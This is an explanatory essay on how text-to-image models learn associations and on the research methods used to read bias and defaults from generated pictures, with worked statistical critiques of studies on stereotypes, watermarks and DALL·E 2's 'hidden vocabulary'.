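# Generated images as evidence of what an image model has learned: methods, pitfalls and the reading of intent

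## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what counts as a learned association

An image generator is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's users alone make 4 billion images a week, according to the company's count in Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Most people who use these programs just want the picture, but some treat the pictures as a sign of what the program has learned about a word, a group of people or itself.

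In *‘Make this face look gay’*, the AI researcher KhudaBukhsh (2026) describes giving 1,002 AI-generated faces to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, two widely used systems, and asking whether each person was gay or straight. Both declined, on the ground that appearance does not reveal orientation. KhudaBukhsh and a group of students then asked the systems to alter the same faces to "look gay" or "look straight". GPT complied more than 70% of the time and Gemini more than 99%. A classifier could tell the faces altered to look gay from those altered to look straight in 83% to 88% of cases, so the alterations followed a pattern. Digital Trends' *AI can’t tell if you’re gay or straight* went further, claiming in the rest of its headline that AI "thinks it knows what both look like".

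The classifier had found regular differences between two sets of pictures, but it had not detected any thinking. KhudaBukhsh writes that the origin of the stereotypes is unclear. One needs to know how the pictures were generated to see how far the headline is from the finding.

### Training and sampling

The image model is the trained network that produces pictures from text. The system is the whole product around it, including any software that changes the prompt or blocks the result.

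Developers train an image model on pictures paired with captions, mostly gathered from the web. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, the best-known generators of the early 2020s, are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damage. In one training step the software takes a picture, mixes in some random noise ε, and hands the network the spoiled picture x, the noise level t and the caption c. The network predicts the noise. The software then computes the squared error,

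‖ε − ε_θ(x, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the error would have been a little smaller. Over a very large number of steps the predictions become good, and they can become good only if the network absorbs what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. Suppose most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women. Restoring a smudge in such a picture as a woman's face will then give the smaller error on average. Nobody has to tell the network anything about nurses.

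A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into lists of numbers, which the image network uses at every step. Developers often take the encoder ready-made from another project. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used one from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Such an encoder can bring in associations from data that the image network was not trained on.

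To make a new picture, the software runs the repair without an original. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats this dozens of times. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, compares the process to finding a constellation because somebody has said that one is there. Salvaggio also writes that the model steers towards the most average cat it can find in the noise, which is true of a single step but not of the whole process. At each step, the prediction with the smallest expected error is an average over all the clean pictures that might lie under the noise. As the noise thins out, fewer candidates remain, and the process settles on one. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "cat" show tabbies and 30% show black cats, a well-trained model draws a tabby about seven times in ten, rather than a blend of the two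 every time.

The model has therefore learned a distribution, written p(image | prompt), which gives the probability of each possible picture for a given prompt. A finished picture is one draw from this distribution. The draw depends on the starting noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. Using the same model, prompt, settings and seed reproduces the picture, apart from small differences between computers, while changing only the seed gives a new draw.

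Unaided draws tend to follow the prompt rather loosely, and nearly all diffusion software corrects for this with a setting called guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, ε_prompt, and one with an empty prompt, ε_empty. The software then exaggerates the difference:

ε_used = ε_empty + w × (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

When the guidance scale w is 1, the prompt has its ordinary influence. Users of Stable Diffusion commonly set w to around 7, which makes the pictures match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more.

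Since 2025 several companies have moved image generation inside the language model. OpenAI did so with GPT‑4o in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, unlike the diffusion models of the DALL·E series. An autoregressive model builds a sequence piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the earlier ones. A language model does this with fragments of words, and a native image generator continues the sequence with pieces that stand for parts of a picture. How OpenAI turns those pieces into pixels is partly guesswork. According to Interconnects AI, the best guess is that a diffusion model refines a rough autoregressive pass. A sample picture in the German edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *Jetzt neu*, hints at the same design. It shows a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion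 stage to pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, proposes a classification method for identifying the design from the generated pictures.

A picture now depends on the whole conversation, including uploaded images, as well as on the last prompt, and this is the important change for anyone reading pictures as evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and live web search before the drawing starts. Images 2.6, which followed in November 2026, lets developers set how much the model plans a scene. Chance can enter through the planning as well as through the noise. Developers also have fewer controls than Stable Diffusion users do. OpenAI's guide to its image generation tool lists options for size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to generate or edit, but no seed or guidance setting.

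A commercial system adds further layers between the user and the image model:

- User memory feeds in facts from earlier chats: the writer of TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend* got a good likeness of a working life without supplying any details.
- Prompt rewriting expands or alters the request before the image model receives it; in OpenAI's own example, a plain request for a cat hugging an otter gains the words "cute and friendly", and with DALL·E 3, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*, the rewriting put the cows of "A dairy farm" on pasture every time.
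- Filters, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out, check the request before generation and the finished picture before the user sees it, and other filters have already removed material from the training data.
- Later tuning trains the model further on people's judgements of which pictures look better, and so shifts the whole distribution towards what the raters liked.

The prompt rewriting is itself random. Microsoft warns customers of its Azure cloud service that they cannot turn it off for DALL·E 3, and that it may rewrite the same prompt in many ways.

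### Defining a learned association

Take an attribute A, such as "the picture shows a woman". A learned association between a prompt and A is a difference in probabilities that the model acquired in training:

p(A | prompt) − p(A | baseline)

The baseline may be another prompt or an outside figure, but whoever reports an association has to state it.

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, estimate the first term, p(concept | prompt), by counting. They generate multiple pictures for each prompt, have an object detector list the concepts in each picture, and use the share of pictures containing a concept as the estimate. In one test they gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts of the form "A photo of a young person jogging", varying the age and the verb. The detector found "woman" in roughly 60% of the jogging pictures and "man" in about 80% of the running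 pictures. These prompts are neutral, meaning that they do not state the attribute under study, in this case sex. The two verbs are near-synonyms, so each is a good baseline for the other. If the running pictures without a man all showed a woman, the share of pictures showing a woman would differ by some 40 percentage points between the two verbs. This is only approximate, because the detector also uses labels such as "boy".

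The choice of baseline can change the answer. Abdel Magid and colleagues reran an earlier study that used the names of professions as prompts, and found women in 28% of the pictures. Women make up 47% of the workforce in the US labour figures they cite, so the pictures fall 19 points short of that baseline and 22 points short of an even split. Against the same model's pictures of "a person", the gap could be any size, including zero, because the model may draw men that often whatever the prompt. Comparing the pictures with the labour figures tests whether they resemble the American workforce, but isolating what the profession words contribute requires the comparison with "a person".

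This is also what separates an association from a default, which is whatever the model draws for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. For "a person with a disability", nearly every picture in the same study contained a wheelchair. That is a default, and very probably an association too, since few prompts about people produce wheelchairs. But suppose a model draws every adult as about thirty. Its librarians will be about thirty by default, and the word "librarian" will have no association with that age at all. (A default image, the near-identical picture that some models return for many prompts they do not recognise, is the extreme case.)

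A memorised picture can look like a learned association. When one image occurs many times in the training data, a model may reproduce it almost exactly, so every attribute of that image appears with the prompt close to 100% of the time. Because this rate comes from duplicates of a single file, it is weak evidence of how the word and the attribute go together in the rest of the data.

A learned association reflects what people photographed, posted and captioned, and what developers kept in the training data. It is not a fact about the world, and it is still an association even if it happens to match the official statistics.

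The hardest distinction to draw is between an association and a belief. Believing something means taking it to be true, and a system can draw one thing more often than another without taking anything to be true. Following the prompt "Make this face look gay" means drawing a convention, which a human caricaturist could do while thinking the convention nonsense. The refusals don't establish the opposite belief either, since developers train systems to refuse. KhudaBukhsh's team found that the association affected how the two systems described pictures as well as how they made them. When asked to describe the people in the altered pictures, the systems mentioned fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions and sport more often for the "straight" ones. Whether such a broad association is enough for a belief depends on what else one thinks a belief requires.

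### How sampling can sharpen an association

Even a correctly measured frequency need not equal the one in the training data. Suppose that an attribute has 70% of the weight for some prompt and its alternative has 30%, and that guidance squares the relative weights. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and the attribute's new share is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

It now appears in about 84% of the pictures, and cubing the weights would raise that to about 93%. A majority in the data becomes a larger majority in the output, so someone who counted the pictures correctly and took 84% as the share in the training data would overestimate it by 14 points.

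This is an illustration and not the exact behaviour of guidance, which works on predictions of noise and knows nothing of a list of attributes. In the idealised theory, guidance of strength w draws from a distribution proportional to

p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

With w = 2, this gives the squaring result if the attribute and its alternative are equally common without a prompt and if, within each group, all pictures fit the prompt equally well. If the attribute instead has a 70% share both with and without the prompt, the formula leaves the share at 70%, because the prompt favours neither side. Guidance therefore magnifies associations and leaves pure defaults unchanged in this idealised case, which real samplers only approximate.

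### The chain of inferences

People who draw conclusions from generated pictures rely on a series of inferences, which they often leave unstated. From one picture they infer what the system usually produces, then what the image model would produce without the system's other layers, then what the training data contained, and finally either something about the culture that produced the data or somebody's intention. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are sound.

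Salvaggio's essay, first published in 2022, is unusually useful here because it tests most of the links on a single example. It begins with one DALL·E 2 picture of "humans kissing", in which a woman kisses a reluctant-looking man. Nine more pictures from the same prompt also showed only couples made up of a man and a woman. That is weaker evidence about the system's distribution than it looks, because a system that drew same-sex couples a tenth of the time would still produce nine pictures without one in 39% of attempts (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Salvaggio also picked these nine for being notable, so even this calculation overstates their strength as evidence.

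Drawing conclusions about the image model from the behavior of the whole system was no safer. DALL·E 2 drew two men kissing, but a request for two women kissing triggered a warning about explicit content, which came from a rule outside the model. OpenAI later began adding words such as "gay" and "Asian" to users' prompts without telling them, and the same request then produced varied couples. Someone who saw only the pictures might have concluded that the image model had learned something new.

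DALL·E 2's training data was not public, so Salvaggio searched LAION, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion, and found that its pictures for "kissing" were almost exclusively of women kissing women. This contradicted the obvious guess, that stock photographs of heterosexual couples had crowded out everyone else. Salvaggio's revised explanation is that OpenAI's filter for sexual content had removed the pictures of women kissing women before training. This is plausible, since OpenAI had reported that an early version of the filter reduced the number of women in generated images, but nobody outside the company could confirm it without the filtered data. A similar inference about StyleGAN, an older generator of faces, proved correct. Salvaggio had noticed that it distorted Black women's faces more than others, guessed that the training data held few of them, and found that they made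 up less than 3% of the images, against nearly a quarter for white women. The essay's opening claim that every AI image is "an infographic about the dataset" is best treated as a hypothesis about the filtered dataset, which still has to be checked.

Even a correct inference about the training data is only indirect evidence about the culture. LAION's kissing pictures reflect what pornographic sites and stock agencies publish, which is a poor guide to who kisses whom in real life.

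Some commentators explain the output of the whole chain with a single claim about what the machine has learned. Sadki (2026) recounts how the researcher Arsenii Alenichev asked a system for Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children. The system refused. A more complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but further versions drifted back to a white doctor with Black children. Sadki concludes that the machine has taken in so much colonial imagery that it is "now incapable of imagining" the reverse, but the system had produced it once. The refusal may have come from a filter, and the drift could have arisen as easily in prompt rewriting or repeated editing as in the image model.

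People who infer an intention from a generated image may attribute it to the company or to the model. When Salvaggio reads a social bias into the warning about women kissing, at least a company wrote the rule and could be asked about it. In January 2026, many users instead ascribed an intention or a feeling to the model when they asked ChatGPT for a picture of how they treated it and got what Firstpost called the chatbot's imagined "feelings". If the model has learned an association, we can predict how often a robot in such a picture will look tired. If it had an aim, we should be able to predict something more, for instance that it would pursue the same end by other means when the first is blocked, which we can't test by counting tired robots.

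## Prompting designs used to study image generators

A single picture can start an inquiry but is seldom enough to settle it, so researchers generate pictures in series and deliberately vary the prompts. Many of them work in media studies, sociology or global health, and most have no more access to commercial systems than any other user. Colombo, Niederer and De Gaetano (2026), in *From prompt engineering to prompt design*, call this practice prompt design. Prompt engineering, by contrast, aims for an attractive or technically polished picture by adding detail to the prompt so that as little as possible is left open. Researchers usually remove detail because they are studying what the system supplies unasked.

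The idea comes from query design, a practice in digital methods. Researchers word a search-engine query so that they can learn about a public debate, or about the search engine itself, from the results.

### Five designs

Colombo and colleagues distinguish five designs, which in outline work like this:

| Design | What the researcher does | What it is meant to reveal | What it takes for granted |
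|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Makes the prompt as generic as possible and generates many pictures | Bias in what the system fills in | The image model receives the generic prompt unchanged |
| Comparative | Changes the model, the term, the place or the year, and keeps the rest | Differences between models or between words | Nothing else changed at the same time |
| Evocative | Requests "more" of some quality | The model's logic and its training data | The features that grow are those most closely tied to the word |
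| Provocative | Submits requests near the limit of what the provider allows | Content moderation | A refusal comes from a rule and not from a fault |
| Reverse-engineered | Starts from a picture, has software describe it, and uses the description as a prompt | What the software registers and what it loses | One can tell errors of description from errors of drawing |

Prompt rewriting can complicate ambiguous prompting, which looks like the simplest design. If a system rewrites a generic prompt before the image model receives it, the researcher may be studying the details that a language model tends to add. DALL·E 3's rewriting, for example, added a pasture to every dairy farm prompt.

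Gray (2025), in *visual methods*, gives an example of evocative prompting from a masterclass that Niederer and Colombo taught. Gray asked for "more Hakka" and ended up with a landscape densely packed with tulou, the large earthen communal houses of the Hakka people in south-eastern China. Exaggeration favours features that a picture can multiply or enlarge, such as buildings, over those it can't, such as dialect. The feature that grows need not be the one with the strongest association, so the image does not establish that the system ties "Hakka" more closely to a building than to a language or a cuisine. In a chat system, the language model also affects what each round adds. With an open diffusion model, a researcher can avoid that influence by fixing the seed and raising the guidance scale in steps instead of adding words.

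In provocative prompting, researchers compare requests that differ in one respect and record which ones the system fulfils, alters or declines. A refusal counts as a result, so they do not need to obtain the forbidden picture. In a mild example, DALL·E 2 treated requests for two men kissing differently from requests for two women kissing. King's College London's *Visual Methods for Digital Research masterclass* presented the design as a tool for research on content moderation. Filters make mistakes and companies adjust them without notice, so researchers need to repeat each comparison several times and record the date.

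Reverse-engineered prompting lets a researcher tell which step introduced each change, because the text between the original picture and the new one can be read. Suppose the software describes a photograph of a street market in Lagos as "a busy African market", and the picture generated from that description has straw roofs. The researcher can see that the description left out the city and that the generator added the roofs. If the researcher repeats the loop, small losses add up and the picture drifts towards whatever the two programs do by default.

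The other prompting designs depend on comparative prompting because it supplies the baseline needed to identify an association. It can compare words within one model or compare different models. In *AI Methodology Map*, Omena, Autuori and colleagues compared models by analysing race stereotypes in image collections from nine applications. Such applications differ in image model, filters and prompt rewriting, so a difference between two of them can only be attributed to the whole systems until their components have been examined separately.

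### The biodiversity experiments

Colombo and colleagues illustrate their designs with the word "biodiversity", comparing pictures across models, geographical contexts and the years 2023 and 2024. The work grew out of the Digital Methods Initiative's summer project *Prompting for biodiversity* (2023), which examined how generators depict the concept and how their pictures might shape public ideas about species loss. Biodiversity covers variety among genes, species and ecosystems, most of which a single photograph could not show. An image generator therefore has to supply almost all of the picture's content, which makes the word a good subject for an ambiguous prompt.

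The experiments produced idealised pictures that strongly emphasised beauty, and showed that each model had a recognisable "house style" that persisted over time. *Prompting as Research* (2026), a University of Amsterdam lecture built around a biodiversity case, adds that the generated pictures were stereotypical and represented the world unevenly.

The house styles complicate the finding about beauty. If a model adds golden light and saturated greens to every landscape, their presence in the biodiversity pictures reflects the model's default rather than an association with the word. Researchers can separate the two by prompting the same model with "a ploughed field" and "a drained marsh" and checking how much of the beauty remains. Whatever these pictures share with the biodiversity pictures belongs to the house style.

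The styles lasted even though the leading companies replaced their image models between 2023 and 2024, so they probably come from something the companies carried over, such as how they select training pictures or the tastes of the people who rate the results. The comparison over time cannot show which of these is responsible.

Colombo and colleagues also used large language models as assistants in analysing the pictures, under continual supervision rather than as an automatic procedure.

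### Salvaggio's method: from a striking picture to the data

The five designs start from a word or a comparison. The method that Salvaggio sets out in Cybernetic Forests starts from a picture that has caught somebody's eye. It has six steps:

1. Generate pictures until one stands out.
2. Describe it literally, including the dull parts.
3. Generate more with the same prompt, and keep those that also stand out.
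4. List what the kept pictures show often or render well, and what they lack or render badly.
5. Work out which data, or which rule of the provider, would produce that list, and look at the training data if they are open.
6. Return to the first picture with the resulting hypothesis, then run the prompt again and count every picture, for and against.

In the third step, the researcher deliberately keeps interesting pictures instead of sampling at random. Salvaggio calls random downloading a mistake at this stage because the aim is still to find out why the first picture was striking. Nine pictures are enough to fill a grid, though Salvaggio suggests 18 or 27 in practice and has sometimes generated as many as 120. Selecting pictures this way does no harm as long as they are used only to suggest a hypothesis. At the end, the researcher also looks at pictures chosen without regard to their interest,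 and the journal version of the essay likewise extends the hypothesis to a more random sample.

The method rests on the claim that generated images are infographics of a dataset. An ordinary infographic turns a table of numbers into a picture, with axes or a key that let the reader recover the numbers. For a generated image, the table would hold the frequencies of visual patterns in the training pictures, but there is no key. Salvaggio therefore infers how common a pattern was in the training pictures from how strongly it shows in the generated ones. Something that appears 100,000 times in a million training pictures gives a strong signal and will turn up often and in fine detail, while something that appears 100 times gives a weak signal and will be rare, distorted or absent.

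This reasoning uses two kinds of evidence: how often a thing appears and how well the model draws it. Salvaggio used the second kind to infer from StyleGAN2's distorted faces that its training set had few Black women. Few readings of generated images have been checked this well, because Salvaggio made the prediction before opening the dataset and the model had been trained on that same dataset. The check confirmed that the faces were scarce, but not that scarcity caused the distortion. One could test that by checking whether the model also distorts the faces of other groups that are equally rare in the dataset.

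When a generator draws something badly, that thing may be rare in the training data or merely hard to draw, and telling which requires a further test. Photographs of people contain a great many hands, for example, yet the generators of the early 2020s gave them too many fingers. Salvaggio attributes this to the models having no way to constrain the number or length of fingers.

The same doubt hangs over the DALL·E 2 kisses. Besides the absence of same-sex couples, Salvaggio noticed that the partners seemed hesitant, as though an invisible barrier stood between their faces. At least four explanations fit:

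- OpenAI's training data held no pictures of kissing.
- The data held mostly stock photographs, in which actors kiss because a photographer has asked them to.
- A filter had removed the more passionate kisses as sexual content.
- The model could not draw two mouths in contact, much as it could not draw hands.

Salvaggio found stiff stock photographs of this kind in LAION, which favours the second explanation, but this is only indirect evidence about DALL·E 2, so several hypotheses had not been ruled out. Evidence of this sort is also becoming scarcer because current systems rarely distort faces or hands. Someone reading generated images now has to rely on what recurs and what is missing.

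Before counting the images in the last step, the researcher has to say what number would refute the hypothesis, because a few counterexamples will not. Salvaggio rightly points out that ten good pictures among two thousand bad ones, about half of one percent, do not refute the claim that a signal is weak. A prediction that fewer than 5% of the couples will be of the same sex is much easier to refute than the claim that "same-sex couples are a weak signal."

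### Synthetic probes

In *Synthetic Probes*, the sociologist De Seta (2024) recounts six months of work with ModelScopeT2V, a text-to-video model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in March 2023. De Seta wanted to know how the model would represent its country of origin.

The shortest prompts, "China" and "Chinese", were nearly useless. More than half of the clips showed undulating blobs or stripes, and the others ranged from blurry cities to shapeless maps. Adding a noun helped. For a prompt such as "Chinese architecture", de Seta generated five or six clips, then ten, twenty or thirty, and stopped when new clips no longer seemed to add anything, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. De Seta then moved to a related prompt, for instance from "Chinese city" to the names of particular cities. The collection grew to more than 1,000 four-second clips from over 80 prompts.

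Small changes in wording had large effects. "Chinese man" gave long shots of featureless figures walking on grey pavements, while "man, China" gave colourful close-ups. Other prompts gave more similar results than one would expect. "Chinese landscape" produced aerial views of wooded mountains, "Chinese village" produced the same mountains with brown wooden houses, and "Chinese city" produced aerial views of streets instead of mountains. Every clip for "Chinese couple" showed a man and a woman.

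De Seta calls such prompts synthetic probes, after the cultural probes of design research, which are packages of objects and tasks that designers hand out to get an impression of people's tastes and wishes. In a benchmark, researchers fix the prompts before they see any results, give every model the same ones and compute a score. De Seta instead changed the prompts in response to the results, dropping wordings that produced noise and keeping those that produced a recognisable China. This procedure supports de Seta's warning against treating the outcome as an objective method of inquiry. A percentage calculated from the thousand clips would describe the prompts de Seta settled on, with no way to tell how far it held for others. Saturation is also one person's judgement that the surprises have stopped, and a rare kind of clip might have come next.

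The best-supported finding concerns the watermark of Shutterstock, an American stock agency. All the clips carried an imitation of it, though no prompt mentioned it. Alibaba's researchers had trained the model partly on WebVid, a collection of ten million Shutterstock preview clips, so documents confirm that the imitation came from the training data.

The watermark also changes how to interpret everything else in the clips. The model came from a Chinese company, but it accepted only English prompts and had learned much of how to generate motion from an American agency's catalogue. The aerial shots of mountains may reflect what stock photographers film in China, or how they film mountains anywhere. Generating a few dozen clips from the prompt "Norwegian landscape" would help distinguish these explanations.

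### The toolkit of Munn, Magee and Arora

De Seta needed records of how Alibaba had built the model, as well as the clips, to explain the watermark. In *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) make examining how a model was built a regular part of studying its images. Their toolkit, which they try out on Stable Diffusion, has three parts: unmaking the ecosystem, unmaking the data and unmaking the output. They regard these as modes of inquiry rather than recipes, but each comes with questions that readers can ask about other models.

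To study a model's ecosystem, researchers ask who paid for the model, who owns it, what the licence allows and what people do with it. Stable Diffusion was developed jointly by a research group at the University of Munich, the non-profit organisation LAION and the London company Stability AI. The licence lets anyone modify the model and makes users responsible for how they use it. Users have since produced a great many variants, and Munn and colleagues note how many of these focus on anime, pornography and fantasy heroines. A picture found online and labelled "Made with Stable Diffusion" may therefore come from a variant that a hobbyist trained on a few thousand pictures of one kind, and those pictures may account for everything striking in the result.

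A researcher examining the training data asks where the pictures came from, who selected them and what the selection left out. LAION's developers gathered five billion pictures from web pages, each with its descriptive text from the page's code. The last rounds of training used a subset that excluded watermarked and low-resolution pictures and any with a predicted aesthetic score below 5. When Munn and colleagues sorted the data by this score, oil paintings consistently ranked near the top. This selection may explain the idealised look of the biodiversity pictures, at least in models of this family, because the developers had already favoured pleasing pictures before anyone typed "biodiversity".

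Munn and colleagues generated small grids of pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SDXL 0.9. In both versions, the prompt "Portrait of a lawyer" produced only figures who appeared to be men. They were all white in the older version, while the newer one included several men of colour. The pictures of nurses all showed young, conventionally beautiful women, most of them white.

The prompts for the nurses were less simple than the one for the lawyers. The older version of the model received "nurse, hyper realistic, 4k", and the newer one received a longer prompt that named professional photography and a brand of camera, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. People attach phrases like "hyper realistic, 4k" to polished digital art, which has its own conventions about women's faces. The smooth skin may therefore come from "hyper realistic" as much as from "nurse". The natural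 control would be "lawyer, hyper realistic, 4k". A grid of nine women is also not strong evidence of exaggeration, because about seven in eight American nurses are women, and nine picked at random would all be women about 30% of the time. The images of lawyers are better evidence, because that profession is much more mixed.

### Prompting against the default

The prompts described so far don't specify the attribute under study. A counter-stereotype prompt specifies the opposite of what the system usually draws. If the system still draws its default despite that instruction, the default is more than a way to fill in missing information.

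In the best-known example, Arsenii Alenichev, then at Oxford, and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse a familiar image of charity, the white doctor among suffering Black children. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the generator did well when asked for Black African doctors or suffering white children separately, but had trouble putting both in one picture. The researchers then made the prompts more specific, asking for Black African doctors giving food, vaccines or medicine to white children who were poor or suffering.

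Testing the halves of the prompt separately rules out the simplest explanation, that the model could not draw one of the figures at all. The model may still have learned who helps whom from decades of aid photography, or it may have attached the adjectives to the wrong nouns. The second error was common in image models in 2023, when a request for a red cube on a blue ball could easily produce a blue cube on a red ball.

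The conventional scene, with a white doctor and Black children, serves as a control because its prompt uses the same adjectives and nouns as the reversed one, with a Black doctor and white children. Comparing the two helps separate confusion about which adjective goes with which noun from an association learned from colonial imagery. Suppose the system draws the conventional scene correctly in 90% of pictures and the reversed scene in 15%. Confusion about adjectives should harm both equally, so the 75-point gap would point to the association. If both were correct about half the time, confusion alone would be enough to explain the failures.

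In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi and colleagues used a prompt with only one person in the scene, which makes confusion between people a less likely explanation for the result. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a wealthy African man and his house" and consistently got a plainly dressed Black man beside a mud hut, much as they did without the word "wealthy". Similar prompts about an American man gave quite different pictures. They conclude that careful wording by users and safeguards added by companies often fail to undo a stereotype. Later researchers have tested counter-stereotype prompts on a much larger scale.

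Alenichev returned to the subject with Kingori and colleagues (2024) in *The elephant in the room*, using a prompt that did not contradict familiar imagery. They gave Midjourney 5.1 the words "doctors help children in Africa", and one of the pictures showed an elephant as the doctor, in charge of a group of children. They call the elephant a predictable product of a long history of real pictures that present Africa as a savannah full of animals, rather than a glitch. Their examples include animated films, tourist advertising and a tweet in which Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes.

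The evidence for the link is thin. As an exercise, Alenichev and colleagues searched online for such stereotypes as fast as they could, and within a minute found a website offering volunteers in Ghana time with elephants. This shows that such pictures exist, but not that they outnumber pictures of African clinics in Midjourney's training data, which the company has not published. The history explains very well why an elephant might appear with the word "Africa", but less well why it replaced the doctor. Models of that generation were prone to confusing roles, which is at least as plausible an explanation for the replacement.

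Image models have improved greatly since then, but the default has persisted. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* reported on tests that gave Google's newest image generator at the time the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Two exceptions would be 10% of 20 pictures or about 2% of 90, so the default was strong whatever the exact number of pictures.

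This prompt was neutral, however, so the result cannot show whether the system would have drawn a Black volunteer on request. Sadki recounts that Alenichev tried to get the reversed scene from a later system and finally succeeded, but lost it again over further versions. Together, the reports suggest that newer systems can draw the counter-stereotype but still do not do so unless asked.

Nano Banana Pro also sometimes added unrequested logos of large charities. Like the Shutterstock watermark, these logos suggest where the model learned the scene, in this case partly from charities' own publicity. They are weaker evidence than the watermark, because a language model that plans the picture as a charity poster could add a logo just to suit that format.

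### Finding hypotheses and testing them

A statistician would object that most of this work tests nothing. The researcher looks at pictures, forms an idea, adjusts the prompt until the idea shows up clearly, and then presents the pictures the idea came from as evidence for it. Almost any large set of pictures contains some pattern that will look meaningful to someone searching for one.

The practitioners largely accept the description but deny that it is a fault. Salvaggio writes that the method should produce questions for further research rather than statistical claims, though others could design studies to quantify its findings. Munn and colleagues say that their experiments are "not necessarily about" proving bias, and that they want to open a longer critical discussion. De Seta values the probes partly because they can fail in unexpected ways. For Colombo and colleagues, prompt design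 is also a way to intervene in these systems, which is a different purpose from measuring them.

This division of labour is reasonable, because exploration finds the variables worth counting. Nobody could have written a benchmark for imitation watermarks before seeing one, and a survey that counted only men and women would have missed the elephant in a white coat. But this defends exploration only as a way to raise questions, and the papers also make assertions. They make a universal claim about how image models work, that *every* generated image is an infographic of its dataset, and a causal claim, that the elephant is the product of centuries of colonialism. Both claims need the kind of support that their authors say the method was never meant to give.

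Some researchers checked their interpretations against the training data, as Salvaggio did with StyleGAN2. De Seta could match the watermark to a documented dataset, but did not compare the aerial views or the couples with the clips in it. Munn and colleagues studied LAION and generated images of lawyers, but did not count the lawyers in LAION. For the wider pattern they cite Luccioni and colleagues, who analysed more than 96,000 images from three models and found that white people and men were over-represented. Salvaggio's DALL·E 2 hypothesis and the account of the elephant remain unconfirmed because OpenAI and Midjourney have not released their training data.

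Even when a model's training data is closed, researchers can test many hypotheses about what it learned by generating new images. If a model learned who helps whom from aid photography, it should have more trouble showing Black doctors treating white children in a village clinic than showing a Black chess teacher with white pupils, a scene for which charities have produced no stock of images. Anyone with access to the model can run this comparison. The result can count against the hypothesis if the researcher writes down the prediction first and keeps every image.

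## What generators draw when the prompt tells them little

An image generator always returns a picture, even when the prompt gives it nothing to use. People have tried invented words, instructions that only state what to avoid, and captions that have been through so many rounds of copying that nothing of the original request remains. Some of the resulting pictures recur so regularly that viewers have taken them as evidence of something within the model, such as a private language or a hidden inhabitant.

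The guidance formula already implies that some subjects will recur. If the prompt carries no information, the model makes the same prediction with and without it, so guidance has no difference to amplify. The image is then a draw from p(image), the model's distribution with no prompt, in which some subjects are common. A nonsense word is seldom completely uninformative, because its letters still shift the prediction slightly and guidance multiplies the shift.

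### The hidden vocabulary of DALL·E 2

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL·E 2 usually drew meaningless strings of letters. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used such strings as new prompts. From a picture made with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", they took "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced pictures of birds. When they repeated the farmers prompt, they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which gave bugs and pests in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the bird and bug strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that DALL·E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary, and suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfered with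 their vegetables.

A word in a vocabulary keeps its meaning when the rest of the sentence changes, so a 3D render of a beetle still shows a beetle. When the researcher Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the phrase for bugs, he got undersea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. The phrase for birds was more consistent, though Daras and Dimakis found that it produced flying insects in some styles.

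Whether bugs in half of the pictures are a lot depends on how often other nonsense prompts produce bugs. Suppose DALL·E 2 drew bugs in 20% of its pictures for nonsense prompts, whatever the letters. About 3% of nonsense phrases would then show bugs in at least five of their first ten pictures, so someone who tried twenty phrases would have roughly an even chance of finding a "word for bugs". Daras and Dimakis write that finding robust phrases took a lot of experimentation. They also accepted any subject a phrase produced instead of naming one beforehand, and almost anything found on a farm would have suited a conversation between farmers.

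The phrase for birds was too consistent to dismiss in this way, but word fragments may explain it. *The Market in the Model* (2026) explains that CLIP's text encoder works with a fixed set of 49,152 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, and a tokenizer splits other words into pieces. An invented word can therefore share pieces with real words that appeared in image captions. The Conversation pointed out in June 2022 that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of a family of birds. Captions with Latin species names mostly accompany pictures of living things, which may be why so many of the phrases produced animals. Hilton's best guess was chance, followed by the same resemblance to a Latin name.

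Guidance amplifies weak links between phrases and subjects, so a subject only slightly linked to a phrase can appear often enough to look like the phrase's definition. Suppose a model draws birds in 5% of its pictures without a prompt, and a phrase fits bird pictures 1.5 times as well as it fits others. In the idealised theory of guidance, a scale of 7 multiplies the odds of a bird by 1.5⁷, or about 17, so birds appear in 47% of the pictures.

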